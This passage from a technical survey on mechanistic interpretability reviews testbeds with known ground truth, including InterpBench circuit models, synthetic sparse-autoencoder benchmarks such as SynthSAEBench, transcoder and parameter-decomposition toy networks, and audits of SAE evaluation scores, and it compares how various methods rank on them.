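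The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while a Tracr model usually has one or two. The extra heads matter because a circuit-finding method should have heads outside the circuit to reject. Each head in the Tracr model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained network, and each MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 Tracr-based models in their main evaluation until every swap they tried, inside or outside the circuit, gave the right result on held-out inputs. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor.

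The remaining model does indirect object identification, the name-completion task studied in GPT-2 Small. It should complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The high-level model is a simplified version of the circuit found by hand. The first step finds where the repeated name first occurred, the second copies the name at that position, and the third raises the score of every other name. Each step has a whole layer to itself.

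#### Do the networks follow their circuits?

Gupta and colleagues measured how often a swap in each component changed the network's output. In 11 of the 16 main models, a swap in any circuit component changed it almost every time. No component outside the circuit changed it more than 9% of the time. Networks trained without the strict loss did much worse, and some components outside their circuits had large effects. However, in the model that copies its input unchanged, at least one component labeled as part of the circuit had no measurable effect, so a method would lose marks for correctly leaving it out.

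Replacing values with averages gave results similar to swapping them, but replacing them with zeros did not. In the model that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones, half of the components outside the circuit changed the output at least 75% of the time when set to zero. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit had no effect on the output, while zeroing one outside component changed it 10% of the time. Gupta and colleagues suggest that either the circuits are not entirely true or zero ablation is unreliable. The loophole in the strict loss accounts for part of the discrepancy, since most of the outside components with large effects varied little from input to input, but Gupta and colleagues could not explain all of the large effects.

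A harder test replaces everything outside the circuit at once. When Gupta and colleagues did this with averages, the 14 models that sort inputs into categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy, while the two that output numbers fell to 52.5% and 0%. The model at 0% computes the fraction of tokens that are "x". Its accuracy rises to 84% if errors of up to 0.25 count as correct, but that is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues note that replacing many components together can push any network into unfamiliar states. Their training had also disturbed only one outside component at a time, so it did not train the networks to withstand this test.

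The circuits in InterpBench are still much more clearly separated from the rest of the model than the best-studied circuit in a language model. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, swapping a component inside the circuit found by hand changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some outside components mattered more than some inside. Swapping the first MLP layer, which that circuit doesn't cover, changed the output 99.9% of the time.

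#### Do they resemble ordinary networks?

To check whether their models were realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained other transformers on the same tasks without imposing a circuit. They first compared histograms of the weights using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, the divergence from the ordinary network was 0.16 for the strictly trained version and 6.87 for the Tracr version.

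They then ran ACDC, the edge-deleting algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, on the strictly trained, ordinary and Tracr networks at many thresholds. At each threshold, they substituted averages for the components that ACDC rejected and recorded the network's accuracy. Across five tasks, the ordinary networks' accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the strictly trained networks and 0.57 with those of the Tracr networks. ACDC was also usually less accurate at finding the true circuit in the strictly trained networks than in the Tracr ones, which suggests that strict training made the known-answer test harder.

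These checks show that the networks resemble other tiny transformers trained on a single task, but not that they resemble language models. A histogram also doesn't show where each weight is in the network, so two networks with matching histograms can organise their computations differently.

### How circuit-finding methods ranked

InterpBench separates circuit-finding methods better than Conmy and colleagues' two compiled models. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by edge-level AUROC, an area-under-the-curve score like the one Conmy and colleagues used.

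They tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing (on both components and edges), and edge attribution patching (EAP). ACDC is slow because it makes a separate swap for every edge. EAP estimates the effects of all the swaps together using the gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to a tiny change in an activation. It multiplies this rate by the difference between an edge's values on the two inputs. The estimate is accurate if the rate stays constant between those values. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between them.

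ACDC did best overall, though not clearly better than EAP-IG. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score of the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in ACDC's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
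| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

Conmy and colleagues' comparison had not found a clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, so the first row was a new result. The second row's result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because an effect size of 0.54 is close to a tie. The paper describes its test as one for unrelated samples, but the p-values match a paired test, which can detect a small lead if it recurs on most tasks. Every method except EAP beat ACDC on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, and nobody has explained this exception.

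#### The small-gradient problem

EAP's poor result may have more to do with InterpBench than with EAP. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the InterpBench models, which they suspect came from training the models until every swap gave the right result. A network trained that far can become so confident that small changes barely affect its output. Suppose swapping an edge's value would flip the answer, but the output stays flat for the first half of the change and then drops sharply. The gradient at the starting point is almost zero, so EAP rates the edge as unimportant. ACDC makes the full swap and detects the flip. EAP-IG also measures gradients at points further along the change, where it can pick up the drop.

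This fits the ranking of those three methods, but it remains a suspicion because Gupta and colleagues did not retrain the models to a lower standard to see whether EAP improved. Subnetwork Probing also relies on gradients, but its edge version came a close third. Earlier work had reported problems with EAP on other models, so the method may simply be weak.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* later reran the five methods on 16 cases, 15 of them from InterpBench, selected so that no two had closely related programs or circuits. The median AUROC was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP-IG, 0.960 for EAP, and about 0.85 for both versions of Subnetwork Probing. EAP had ranked last in the first comparison but was now just behind the top two, so the original result seems to have depended on the choice of models or on how the researchers ran the methods. When the paper computed AUROC from ten fixed circuit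 sizes instead of every possible threshold, EAP-IG ranked first, ahead of ACDC.

These high scores can make a method look better than it is. The median circuit contained only 5.7% of its network's edges, so a method can rank most edges correctly and still put many wrong ones at the top of its list. When ACDC could return no more edges than the true circuit had, a median of 71% of the edges it returned were correct, and it found 56% of the true ones.

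### How far the labels go

The 86 models in InterpBench also include many duplicate circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excluded 48 models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective. Many of the programs apply a single function to each number, such as squaring it or taking its sine, which Tracr always turns into an MLP. A method's average over the collection therefore counts a few simple circuits many times. Adding variety is difficult because strict training often fails, as it did for most of the 30 TracrBench programs tested in the same paper.

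In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten of the known circuits edge by edge and found that the listed edges left out some of what the circuit components contribute. Strict training swaps a component's entire output, so it controls which components matter but not which later components read from them. To reproduce the circuits' behaviour, they had to keep every outgoing connection of every circuit component, which for one task turned 30 edges into 587. The ground truth in InterpBench is therefore a set of components, and the listed edges describe the program better than they describe the trained network. An edge-level score may count an edge as a mistake even though the network uses it.

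Geng and colleagues used the completed circuits, which matched the full models' answers at least 97% of the time on new inputs, to test a common way of choosing between candidate circuits. Researchers usually score each candidate by how close its output stays to the full model's when they replace everything outside it, and prefer the closest. Geng and colleagues made same-sized variants of each known circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. They then checked whether the score favoured the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers on a separate set of inputs.

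When Geng and colleagues replaced the other edges with values from other inputs, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of comparisons between a known circuit and an altered copy. When they used zeros instead, this happened in 77% of comparisons on one task and 72% on another. On the second task, the circuits wrongly ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better ones. The comparison somewhat favours values from other inputs, because they also used such values to decide which circuit was better, but the 61-point gap is too large to attribute to that choice alone.

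Strict training may also make the test easier for some methods than a language model would. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that uses linear regression on recorded activations, without interventions, to find which earlier components predict later ones. On InterpBench it was about as accurate as EAP-IG and much faster. But strict training pushes components outside the circuit towards a constant contribution, which a regression ignores. In a language model, much activity varies with the input but is unrelated to the task, so the regression could find many more misleading correlations there.

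Other researchers have extended the collection or borrowed its training method. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what each component does and traces them back to variables in the original programs. These descriptions can be used to test whether an AI agent can both locate a component and explain it. The extended set has 163 labelled components in 84 circuits, or about two per circuit, so most of these mechanisms are small. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, trains its own model of the name task in the same way to score methods against known edges.

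### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model does one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them, because such small models have too few features to need superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to fix this by training several circuits into one network and making them share MLP layers. They hoped individual neurons would respond to unrelated things, as they do in language models.

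Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed circuits by hand for four tasks. Two of the tasks are checking whether a string of brackets is balanced and whether it has more opening than closing brackets. The other two are removing consecutive duplicates and removing every token that has appeared before. A token at the start of each input indicates the task, and one attention head is reserved for reading it. Changing this token to switch tasks could leave a letter in a bracket problem, so they replaced any token that did not belong to the new task with a random one from that task's vocabulary.

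Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training to close a second loophole. The original strict loss disturbs one component outside the circuit at a time, so two spare heads could both do part of the circuit's work, and a later layer could use whichever one was intact. Their version disturbs each outside component with 50% probability, so that sometimes none of the spare heads is available. They had no direct evidence that the earlier models contained such backups, but Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the 69 models they added after their main evaluation.

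Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the networks, but the project ended before its main test. They did not check whether any neurons served several tasks, and they trained no sparse autoencoders. Tasks that share an MLP layer do not necessarily share neurons, because each could use its own. Four simple tasks may also be too few to exceed a network's capacity.

They also reported that some of the InterpBench models available at the time did not work as intended and that others had only memorised their answers. The five models they considered most reliable include the two number-producing models that did worst when Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit, so the same model can look reliable on one check and poor on another.

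Anders and Garriga-Alonso raise a problem that affects any testbed made by training. If a sparse autoencoder fails to find the features that the circuit should contain, the autoencoder may be at fault, or the network may not work as its builders intended. A researcher can settle the question for a compiled transformer by reading its weights, but has to rely on interventions for a trained one, and the results from InterpBench vary with the kind of intervention.

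## Artificial activations and toy networks with known features

Researchers know which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find if they choose the features first and calculate the activations from them. But no network has used these features to compute anything, so the activations can test methods that look for features but not methods that look for circuits.

### The toy model of superposition

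An influential early example is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reuse the network and write it as

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* is a list with one number per feature. Most of the numbers are zero, and the rest are random values between 0 and 1. The matrix *W* compresses the list into fewer numbers, and its transpose *W*ᵀ expands it again. The *b* stands for learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is trained to reproduce *x*.

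With five features and two dimensions, each column of *W* is an arrow on a plane, and the five arrows often form a regular pentagon. If each arrow has length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a strength of 0.8, the compressed activation is 0.8 times the first arrow. Neighbouring arrows have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so the expanded list contains 0.8 for the first feature and a false 0.25 for each of its two neighbours. Adding a negative constant and then applying ReLU removes the false signals but also weakens the true one. When many features are active together, the false signals add up, so the scheme needs sparse inputs.

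Researchers know the features of this network because they decided what each number in the list stands for. They can read each feature's direction from the matching column of *W*. The network learns those directions during training, so later testbeds omit the network to let researchers choose the directions as well as the features.

### How to measure recovery

Most of these testbeds build an activation *a* from the same equation:

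*a* = *z*₁*c*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*c*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is a feature's direction, with length 1. The variable *z* is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't, and *c* is the feature's strength. The SAE receives only *a* and must recover *v*, *z* and *c* from many examples.

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions *v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (0, 1) and *v*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If the first is active with strength 2 and the third with strength 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). But 2.6 times *v*₁ plus 0.8 times *v*₂ gives the same result, so we can't tell from this activation alone which pair produced it.

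Suppose an SAE learns the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and a second copy of (1, 0). It can reconstruct every activation perfectly, because *v*₃ is a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it has missed the third feature. Researchers use two measures to detect this.

- **Nearest cosine similarity** compares each true feature with the closest learned direction. The scores here are 1, 1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.93.
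- **The mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** pairs each true feature with a different learned direction, choosing the pairs that give the highest total. The third feature can't share (0, 1) with the second, so it gets the spare copy of (1, 0) and scores 0.6. The average falls to 0.87.

MCC is stricter about duplicates, but it averages over only as many pairs as there are entries in the shorter of the two lists. An SAE with 4,000 directions is therefore not penalized for leaving the other 12,000 features unmatched in a set of 16,000.

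Both measures compare only directions, but an SAE with perfect directions can still get feature strengths wrong. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, which leaves an activation of (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions computes strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third appears inactive. Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE avoids such errors if features are so sparse that two are almost never active together, but that it generally can't fully recover the features otherwise.

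*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can reach almost zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. In an example with four features, none of the learned directions lines up with any of them. Training can also stall at a poor solution. In another example, one of two learned units responds to both features and outputs their average, while the other never becomes active. Small changes to either stage of the SAE alone don't reduce the error, so training can stay at this solution without separating the features.

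### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on a larger scale. They tested four popular kinds of SAE, which differ in how they limit the number of active latents. (A latent is one of an SAE's learned directions, together with the rule for when it is active.)

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input.
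- BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka makes a small group of latents reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the small one, and so on. This encourages the SAE to put general features first.

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the true values, which is impossible to arrange for a language model.

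When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching a given feature that closely. Yet the three failing SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.

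Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features frequencies ranging from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, because SAE latents trained on language models show a similar long tail. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The feature frequencies help explain how SAEs that differ so much in feature recovery can reconstruct equally well. Under these settings, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore ignore the rare features with little loss in reconstruction. The three weaker SAEs presumably reconstructed the rest using latents that mix several features.

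Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed limit on active features for each input, which leaves less room for training to find other solutions. They did not test this explanation, and they suspect the advantage is an artefact of the simple set-up. On a language model's activations, TopK and the other SAEs scored only slightly better than versions of themselves with some parts frozen at random values.

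### SynthSAEBench

Features in a language model are unlikely to be independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) designed *SynthSAEBench* to include some of the structure that Korznikov and colleagues left out. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and generates each activation in four steps.

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between them, and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds determine how common each feature is, from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
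2. It gives each active feature a random strength.
3. It applies a hierarchy. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. A "golden retriever" feature, for example, would require "dog", which would require "animal". Only one child of the same parent can be active at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
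4. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds the results, and adds a small constant vector.

About 34 features are active in a typical activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Besides scoring the latents' directions, they scored how well each latent detected the true feature it most resembled. The score, F1, combines precision (how often the feature is active when the latent is) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is).

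Of five kinds of SAE trained at several levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, a newer design, did the opposite. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came in between and were nearly equal. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

The best SAE F1 score was about 0.88, while simple linear classifiers, trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two scores don't cover exactly the same features, but the gap suggests that the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. Every feature here is a single direction by design, so the gap can't be attributed to features that aren't single directions, which is how defenders of SAEs sometimes explain poor results on language models.

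#### How Matching Pursuit gets good reconstructions

A Matching Pursuit SAE selects its latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. It stops after a fixed number of selections.

Matching Pursuit is more flexible than an ordinary SAE, which selects all its latents in one pass. To see how it used this flexibility, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed worse, while Matching Pursuit reconstructed better but its MCC and F1 scores fell.

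Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit fits the overlap between feature directions instead of the features themselves. After the first few subtractions, much of the remainder may be a by-product of this overlap. With thousands of latents available, one will often point roughly in the remainder's direction, and selecting it reduces the reconstruction error even if the feature it resembles is inactive. In a language model, where nobody can measure MCC, the lower error would look like an improvement.

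### Why the rankings disagree

Matryoshka SAEs were among the worst in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment and the best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The reason may be that SynthSAEBench arranges features in a hierarchy, while Korznikov and colleagues' features have none. In SynthSAEBench, a general feature is active whenever any of its descendants is, so a small group of latents can explain a lot by learning general features, which the Matryoshka design rewards. When all 3,200 of Korznikov and colleagues' features are equally common, a small group of latents that has to reconstruct activations alone can probably do better by mixing many features than by learning a few of them properly.

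But hierarchy can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last there too. The table shows the average nearest cosine similarity they found with 20 and with 100 active latents.

| SAE | 20 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

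Training details may account for some of the difference. In SynthSAEBench, many Matryoshka latents rarely activate when the SAE may use only a few at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the training loss to revive such latents, which improved the results, especially when few could be active. They also scored recovery by one-to-one matching instead of nearest similarity. Neither team varied these choices separately to find which reverses the ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison also left out TopK, the clear winner in both of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, so "best" there means best of the five they tried.

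Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka usually stayed ahead on MCC and F1 when they changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the hierarchy. But when they made each feature's strength vary widely, the oldest design, which penalises the total strength of the latents, had the best MCC.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic testbed could only be harder for SAEs, since real features are correlated. This is doubtful because their testbed is unusually crowded, with about one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how deep their hierarchy goes. Which SAE performs best depends on such settings, so these testbeds are better for exposing a failure and its cause than for choosing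 an SAE.

### Transcoders that find the wrong mechanism

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder is meant to describe what the layer does. The transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output using many latents, only a few of which are active at a time. It can therefore predict the right output by a different method from the one the layer uses. Detecting this requires a network whose features and computation are both known.

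Olah's (2025) informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that returns the absolute value of every number in a list. The network needs two neurons for each number, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learned almost exactly these two operations for each position.

Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training examples. The network does not treat this list specially, but the transcoder developed a latent that detected the whole list and produced the whole answer, as if the network had memorised it.

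A simplified version with made-up weights shows why training favours this. Only the first three positions matter, so the repeated list is (1, 1, 1).

1. A correct transcoder uses three latents on this list, one for each position. Training penalises every active latent, so a solution with fewer would be cheaper.
2. A single latent can compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2). This equals 1 on the repeated list, and the latent can write a 1 to all three positions.
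3. The original three latents must now stay inactive on this list, or the output would be too large. The first can do this by computing ReLU(*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃), and the other two can change in the same way.
4. On (1, 1, 1) the transcoder now gets the right answer with one latent instead of three. It is also still right on (1, 0, 0).
5. On (1, 1, 0), however, it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the network returns (1, 1, 0). Such lists are uncommon in sparse data, so the errors cost little during training.

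Olah's transcoder had changed in much the same way. The latents for the first three positions had rotated so that they were inactive on the repeated list. Olah also varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorisation appeared.

Olah proposes a remedy based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. In the real network, the first output depends only on the first input. For the repeated list, the memorising transcoder's first output also depends on the second and third inputs. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorising latent, though it left some of the other latents slightly rotated. Olah doubts that an exact match is desirable in a language model, because superposition probably adds small, meaningless entries to the Jacobian. A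 transcoder might also satisfy the penalty with latents that are barely active but have very large weights.

#### Skipped steps

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers use these transcoders to trace circuits in language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a test on a small network with known logic. The network's first layer computes *a* XOR *b* and *c* XOR *d*, and its second layer combines the two results with AND.

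The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using a second-layer latent. Four of its first-layer latents each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and produced the final answer directly. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. In the real network, ablating the only second-layer neuron removes the answer, so the second step is necessary.

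The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because an active latent in the second layer adds to the penalty, while letting an already active first-layer latent write to one more layer adds almost nothing. The transcoder was right on every valid input, so comparing outputs could not have revealed the problem. The evidence that the same thing happens in language models is preliminary.

### Splitting up the weights

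Parameter decomposition is a way to find mechanisms in a network's weights instead of its activations. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

Braun and colleagues tested the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), on the toy model of superposition. When only one feature is active, the network uses only that feature's column of *W*, so they treated each mechanism as a copy of *W* with all the other columns set to zero. A five-feature network should therefore split into five components. Standard matrix factorizations could find at most two, because the network has only two dimensions.

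APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were too small. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the user had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a successor, SPD, that doesn't require this guess. For each input, SPD predicts how important each component is. It then shrinks the components by random amounts, with larger reductions allowed for less important ones, and checks that the output stays the same. A penalty on importance pushes SPD to use as few components as possible.

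The table compares the two methods. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

| Network | Measure | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Relative size | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Relative size | 0.935 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues also made the task harder by inserting an extra matrix that passes its input through unchanged. The five-feature network should then have seven components, one for each feature and two for the two-dimensional extra matrix. SPD found all seven, while APD failed. SPD had room for 20 components in each matrix and left the spare ones almost empty. This matters because SAEs and transcoders tend to split the same features more finely as they get larger.

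#### A toy network with a disputed mechanism

The two methods disagreed about another toy network, and the known answer could not show which was right. Braun and colleagues had trained a network with 50 neurons to compute *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others, so it appeared to be using combinations of neurons to compute all 100.

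Both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 components, one for each input. APD also split the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 components. In SPD's result, these outgoing weights acted as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poorly chosen setting. They give good reasons, such as a closer match to the original network's calculations, but write that they were at first unsure which answer was correct. The network did not provide a known answer to this question, because its builders had specified the task and left the mechanism to training.

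The network may not do what it appeared to do. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) trace its good performance to a side effect of its design. The network represents its 100 inputs as random directions that overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The paper shows that this is equivalent to training the neurons on a different target, ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where *M* is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

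They then trained networks with and without the mixing. Ignoring half of the functions gives an average error of 0.0833. On sparse inputs, no network trained without the mixing beat this figure. Networks trained with it did, and their advantage grew with the amount of mixing up to a point. When Bhagat and colleagues continued training one of these networks without the mixing, its advantage disappeared immediately. The advantage therefore seems to come from compensating for the leakage, not from computing 100 functions. This explanation is incomplete, since a solution they built from *M* alone reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage.

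Parameter decomposition has since moved beyond toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version to a language model with 67 million parameters. This version searches for the combination of cuts that damages the output most, instead of shrinking components at random, so it tests more strictly whether the components are dispensable. However, the language model has no known mechanisms to compare the results with, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in such networks at all.

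## Checking evaluation scores against known features

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model can't count how many of the model's features it has found. They rely instead on proxy scores, which they can compute without knowing the model's true features. Researchers can use testbeds to check these scores as well as the methods. Because the features in a testbed are known, they can see whether better SAEs get better scores.

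### A correct SAE with a poor score

The oldest proxy is reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested it on artificial activations with 50 features, about 11 of which were active at a time. The paper compared an SAE built by hand from the true feature directions with a trained one, allowing each an average of only five active latents. The trained SAE had a lower error than the correct one (2.73 versus 4.88), although its latents mixed several features together.

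Mixing features in one latent can reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. As a simplified example, suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has strength 1 when active, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. When both features are active, the activation is (1, 1). A correct latent for the first feature returns (1, 0), a squared error of 1, while a latent that points halfway between the two features returns (1, 1) exactly. When only one feature is active, its correct latent has no error, and the mixed latent returns (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. The mixed latent therefore has a lower average error if the features occur together on more than a third of the inputs that contain either.

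Anyone choosing by reconstruction would have rejected the correct SAE. This happens when an SAE is limited to fewer active latents than there are active features, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used their testbed to develop a score that helps find this number by measuring the average overlap between the latents' directions. The overlap was lowest when the number of active latents was right. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the number chosen using this score also gave the best results on sparse probing. But sparse probing is itself a proxy, so this result supports the score only to the extent that sparse probing is reliable.

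### How to test a score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures into a standard suite for SAEs trained on language models. Three of them also work on artificial activations:

- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the few latents most related to it. High accuracy means that those latents capture the concept.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one concept, and measures how much more accuracy it loses than classifiers for related concepts.
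- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. It measures how much the classifier improves when the latents most associated with that attribute are gone.

David Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, audited these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity each, on SynthSAEBench, the artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin measured the SAEs' true quality with MCC, which compares directions, and F1, which compares when latents and features are active. Chanin then checked whether each proxy score ranked the SAEs in the same order as these measures did.

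Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*³ − *n*)

*n* is the number of SAEs and *d* is the difference between an SAE's two ranks. Identical orders give +1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1. If two rankings of five SAEs differ only in the order of two neighbours, *ρ* is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Chanin added four SAEs whose rank was certain. An "oracle" used the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features, so its MCC and F1 were both 1. Two degraded SAEs had random weights. In the third degraded SAE, Chanin shuffled the directions, so each latent was active at the right times but output another latent's direction.

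The audit also included negative controls, tasks where a score should not track quality. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Some tasks concerned those features, and the negative controls concerned the 12,288 rarer ones. If a score rises with an SAE's quality even on features the SAE has not learned, the score is probably measuring something other than quality.

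### Which scores tracked true quality

The table gives the rank correlations with MCC among the trained SAEs. The settings are the number of latents the classifier reads (1, 4 or 16) for sparse probing, and the number of latents removed (10, 100 or 500) for TPP and SCR. "Combinations" are concepts that depend on two or three features. For example, "the letter L" might depend on separate features for capital and lowercase.

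| Score | Features tested | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Common, single | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing | Common, combinations | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Rare, single (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing | Rare, combinations (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP | Common | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
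| TPP | Rare (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | Common | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, tracking quality on common features but mostly not on rare ones. But its scores saturate easily. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single common features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also tracked F1 less well, because the classifier can set its own threshold to compensate for a latent that is active too often.

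At its standard setting of 10 latents, TPP had almost no relation to MCC, and at every setting it tracked quality better on the rare features than on the common ones. Chanin suspects TPP responds to some mixing between the two groups. Noise may also contribute. When Chanin ran the standard TPP test five times on one Gemma SAE, the standard deviation of the scores was 39% of their average.

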